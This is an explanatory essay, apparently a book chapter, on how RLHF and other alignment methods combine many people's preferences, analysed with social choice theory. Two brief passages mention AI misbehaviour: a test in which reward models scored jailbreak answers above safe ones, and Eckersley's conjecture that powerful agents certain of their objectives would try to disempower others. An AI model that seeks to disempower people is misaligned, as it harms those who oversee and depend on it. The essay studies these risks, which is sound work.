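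In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported some evidence that teaching a model reasons can work better than teaching it cases. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the model's own misbehaviour on a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test also raised the score but did not improve results on separate audits. These findings are encouraging for an approach based on principles, though they cover only one company's models. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training still often generalizes poorly.

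In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers how much philosophy this requires. He rejects the idea that an AI system's motives must be "exactly right", as they would have to be if people were going to trust it with absolute power. But AI systems will have to extend human concepts to situations unlike any in their training. Philosophers do something similar when they propose a definition of knowledge, test it on Gettier's cases, and then revise either the definition or their judgment about the cases. Carlsmith wants AI systems to extend concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced systems to become able to do so, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to. Checking that will be hard, especially in ethics, where people have no agreed way to evaluate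 the answers.

### Do different definitions of good values agree?

Wentworth suggests that people who study different instances of a concept should arrive at the same definition if that definition is the concept's True Name. This happened with computation, but there are hardly any definitions of good values to compare. Smart and colleagues closely read 94 papers that dealt with human values, drawn from those citing four influential papers on alignment. Most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in.

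Researchers have reached some agreement about form. Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh proposed an axiom that adding the same first step to two histories never changes which is preferred. Bowling and colleagues later proved that, given the other four axioms, this is equivalent to their own fifth axiom if γ may be greater than 1. But both groups started from von Neumann and Morgenstern, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Turing's agreement with Church. It also doesn't settle what an AI should value, since two reward functions can satisfy every axiom and still rank all outcomes in opposite orders. Correct definitions of computation can't differ in this way, because they must identify the same functions as computable.

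## What happens when many people's values are combined in one AI system?

In the usual form of RLHF, engineers pool many people's choices and fit one reward function to all of them. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model treats disagreement as noise, as if everyone were judging the same quantity and sometimes made mistakes. That is reasonable when people are checking arithmetic, but when they disagree about what makes an answer good, the calculation acts as a voting rule that settles the disagreement.

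### The Bradley-Terry loss as a vote count

Let d be the reward of the answer a person chose minus the reward of the one they rejected. Each comparison adds log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) to the Bradley-Terry loss, and the fit makes the total as small as possible. Suppose five people rank three answers:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | A | B | C |
| Two people | B | C | A |

If everyone compares every pair, A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and B beats C by five to none. That gives A 6 wins, B 7 and C 2. The loss is smallest when the rewards are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. B gets the highest reward, even though a majority prefers A to each of its rivals.

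This follows from how the loss changes when one answer's reward rises slightly. The rate of change is the number of wins the formula predicts for that answer minus its actual wins. At the minimum this rate is zero, so the two are equal. Here the formula predicts that A beats B 42% of the time instead of 60%, and C 78% instead of 60%, but the errors cancel in A's total. An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against any opponent, so it has more predicted wins and therefore more actual wins. Ranking by wins is the same as ranking by Borda's points, since an answer gets a point for each answer a person places below it.

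Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for pooled human feedback, assuming that people compare all pairs equally often and that each answer can have any reward. The equation behind it is much older. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Zermelo, whose axioms had blocked Russell's paradox. (This is Daniel Halpern, not the Joseph Halpern who found the gap in Cox's theorem.)

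B is a defensible winner, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank A last. Borda's rule tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, though critics say it favours bland ones. It is more worrying that a routine step in preparing the data can change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, which puts A first.

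### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-application chatbot whose developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 20 units. The information is worth 3.2 units on average, but 80% of customers prefer answers without it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. No method using only such comparisons can always avoid this kind of mistake, because even an unlimited number of them doesn't determine which answer has the higher average utility.

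Pooling causes similar trouble when people judge by different standards. In one of Anthropic's data sets, raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of the prompts, and a model trained on both kinds did so for 25%. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and used the bottom of the range. This reduced the rate to 13%, and the model was only slightly worse at recognizing helpful answers.

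### When everyone prefers the answer that scores lower

In practice, a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the answers instead of setting each reward independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice, where each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features and so is the reward. They prove that the fitted reward can then violate unanimity, one of Arrow's conditions, even though Borda's rule satisfies it.

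The following is a version of their counterexample, with made-up names for the features:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Utility for three people (detail plus warmth) | Utility for two people (minus detail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best-fitting reward is about 0.27 per unit of detail and nothing for warmth. We then add a near-copy of each answer with 0.01 less detail. The copy of M also has 0.02 more warmth, and all five people prefer it to M. But warmth still has less than a tenth of the weight of detail in the new fit, so the copy of M gets a slightly lower reward than M.

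This happens because the same two weights apply to every comparison. The difference between K and M is a hundred times as large as the difference between M and its copy, so the disputed comparisons largely determine the weights. Ge and colleagues prove that the problem affects a broad class of loss functions, including Bradley-Terry. Every linear rule that uses only the majority's preference in each pair can also violate unanimity.

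Their repair fills the places in the ranking one at a time. It considers only rankings that some weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the answers that could come first in such a ranking, it chooses the one that beats the most rivals by majority, then fills each later place the same way. The result matches the majority's ranking whenever one exists and a weighted sum can produce it. But the method requires estimating which answer in every pair the majority prefers and which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues do not claim that it would train a better chatbot.

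### Larger models and better data

Large groups rarely agree unanimously, but unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model that violates unanimity could then give a higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, asked whether more flexible reward models would prevent this.

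Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. It can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the size of the parameters. Three voters and two features are enough in both cases. The proof for polynomials places so many answers in the feature space that only one polynomial of the allowed degree fits them best. It then adds a near-copy of one answer that every voter prefers to the original but this polynomial ranks lower. A more flexible model needs a larger counterexample, so the theorem does not show that a large model will fail on any particular data set. They conjecture that the theorem extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

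Changing the data works better, at least for linear rewards. We can picture each comparison as an arrow in the feature space from one answer to the other. If the arrows are the same length and point equally in all directions, and at least two voters want different things, the fitted reward respects unanimity even for pairs that nobody compared. This can fail if the lengths vary, even when the arrows cover all directions equally. (OpenAI's GPT-6 completed the proof of this, and Hollender and Kraiczy verified it.) Engineers can easily rescale the arrows to the same length, but covering all directions may mean collecting more comparisons.

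Even with ideal data, the fit does not always follow the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If 51% of votes favour one direction and 49% another, a rule that follows the majority ignores the 49%, and a small shift in opinion would reverse the result.

### Near-copies

Language models often produce many rewordings of the same answer, which can change the winner under Borda's rule. The rule gives an answer one win each time a person ranks it above another answer. Suppose six people rank the original answers A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A, so B has 14 wins and A has 12. Now add three rewordings of A, and suppose people split evenly between any two versions of A. Each version of A then has 27 wins and B has 26, so adding the rewordings changes the winning answer from B to A.

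*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) solves this by weighting the answers. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer on the list, so the rewordings of A split one share between them. With these weights, adding a near-copy hardly changes the rewards, provided that small changes to an answer have little effect on people's choices. When the answers are evenly spread out, the method gives the same result as the standard method.

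The drawback is that someone has to define the distance between two answers. A polite refusal and a rude one might be nearly the same, or they might differ in the way that matters most. As in the cube factory example, the result depends on how someone chooses to describe the possibilities.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another repair gives up the single ranking that Arrow's theorem requires. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the answers so that, if you draw one answer from it and one from any other lottery, people on average prefer the first at least as often as the second. When Rosa, Sam and Uma's preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each city a one-third chance. In the example with five people, A beats both rivals by majority, so the lottery always chooses A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues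 that this rule suits language models, which already choose their answers partly at random. A computer can find the lottery quickly for a short list of answers. For open-ended text, a method called Nash learning from human feedback approximates it by training a model against versions of itself.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare these methods by the average utility they deliver. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that someone prefers x to y with probability

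1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

A higher β means people choose more consistently. With β = 5, someone picks the better of two answers about 73% of the time if its utility is higher by 0.2, and about 99% of the time if it is higher by 1. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

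(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β = 5. So for any method, there is some population that gets only about 40% of the average utility it could have had. For large β, maximal lotteries come as close to this limit as any method can, with a distortion of about β/2. The distortion of Borda's rule is at least about β and at most proportional to β². The gap widens when training also keeps the new model close to the original, as developers usually do. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it has no limit at all.

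These are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility a typical population loses. Nash learning would also remove the Pell Grant information, since the majority always wins when there are only two options. Exact copies of an answer do not affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can. The model also infers strength of preference from consistency, so a decisive person with mild preferences can look the same as a hesitant one who cares a lot. Asking each person more questions might help more than changing the rule. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person reveal enough about how preferences vary to pursue any chosen measure of social welfare.

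### Limits on harm

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) start with a separate estimate of each person's preferences. They again assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features. They calculate the AI system's *impact*, a list of how much its choices raise or lower each feature on average, compared with choosing at random. If a system raises detail by 0.3 and lowers warmth by 0.1, someone who weights both at 1 gains 0.2 in utility, and someone who only wants less detail, with a weight of −1, loses 0.3.

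Working with impacts makes the problem much simpler because each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the impacts. The achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so a standard optimization program can find the ones with the highest total welfare. The program can also include limits, such as requiring that nobody be worse off than under random choice. The solution then gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the limit.

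Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider drawing one person at random for each question and following that person's preference. Nobody gains by lying under this method, and a single model can reproduce its average effects. But it can lose almost all the achievable welfare if a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that standard RLHF has nearly the same effect if people always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions resemble those the system will face. This is compatible with the earlier result about Borda's rule, which gives people a reason to lie, as Greta did about the library. That result concerns a system that always picks the answer with the highest reward, while theirs picks each answer with the probability that the fit predicts.

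The tests used four data sets of people's choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems in the online experiment Moral Machine, and answers from language models. The last data set covered 2,387 people and used 15 features. Maximizing total welfare, standard RLHF and random selection all left some of these people worse off than random choice would have. With a limit on harm, nobody fell below the limit, but average welfare dropped, and stricter limits lowered it further. Most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people. Random selection lost only a limited part of the possible welfare in all four data sets, so its worst case did not arise.

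These results depend on the chosen features and on knowing which questions the system will face. Adding up welfare also requires comparing it between people. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify a weighted sum, but the theorem does not determine the weights. Their estimates of how strongly people care again depend on how consistently those people choose.

### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

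Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a single definite objective. Eckersley thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to such systems, since they might be able to compare people's utilities. The results in population ethics by Parfit and Arrhenius are harder to avoid. The earlier example went from ten excellent lives (population A) to a mixture (B) to 10,010 lives barely worth living (C). It is plausible that B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C, but no ranking can satisfy all three claims.

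One response is to leave at least two of the comparisons open. Leaving only one open is not enough, because the other two imply an answer to it: if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. The other response is to give each claim a probability. Every possible ranking makes at least one of the three claims false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, and at least one claim has a probability of 1/3 or more of being false. For a cycle of n claims, the bound is 1/n.

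Learning values from people would not avoid the problem, since people's own judgments contain the same conflicts. Some philosophers would accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a powerful system while people disagree so much. A system that is uncertain about its objective still has to act. It could ask for supervision, choose at random or do nothing, but Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. If it instead picks the option with the highest average score across all the objectives it considers possible, it is using a single ranking again, and that ranking must violate one of the claims.

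Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents that are uncertain of their objectives will do so only if the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The theorems do not prove either conjecture.

### Who votes, and on what?

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues propose using social choice theory to decide which people should give feedback, what kind, and how to combine it. The theory is strongest on how to combine feedback, because researchers can use it to identify the voting rule implicit in a training method and prove what that rule can and can't guarantee. But its theorems apply only after someone has chosen the voters and the options.

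The options people vote on can matter as much as the voting rule. People could vote on individual answers or on general principles for a document such as Claude's constitution. As in the case of the three judges, a majority can accept each principle and still reject a conclusion that follows from all of them together. When people compare answers, the AI system usually writes the options, so an answer it never produces can't win.

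The theorems also don't determine which condition to drop. People who accept every proof in the field can still disagree about the example with five people. Those who think the majority should decide will choose A, and those who want an answer that nobody ranks last will choose B.

These votes are unnecessary when an answer affects only the person who asked, because a developer can fit a reward function to that person's own choices. Halpern and colleagues warn, though, that this may reinforce the views people already hold. A system that allocates kidneys can't be fitted to each person separately, because each of its decisions affects many people.

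The objection is therefore correct that social choice theory cannot replace a political decision about whose views count. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the theory, because developers who use standard RLHF have already decided whose views count, often without noticing. In the Pell Grant example, the company gave high-income students four fifths of the votes just by asking its own customers.
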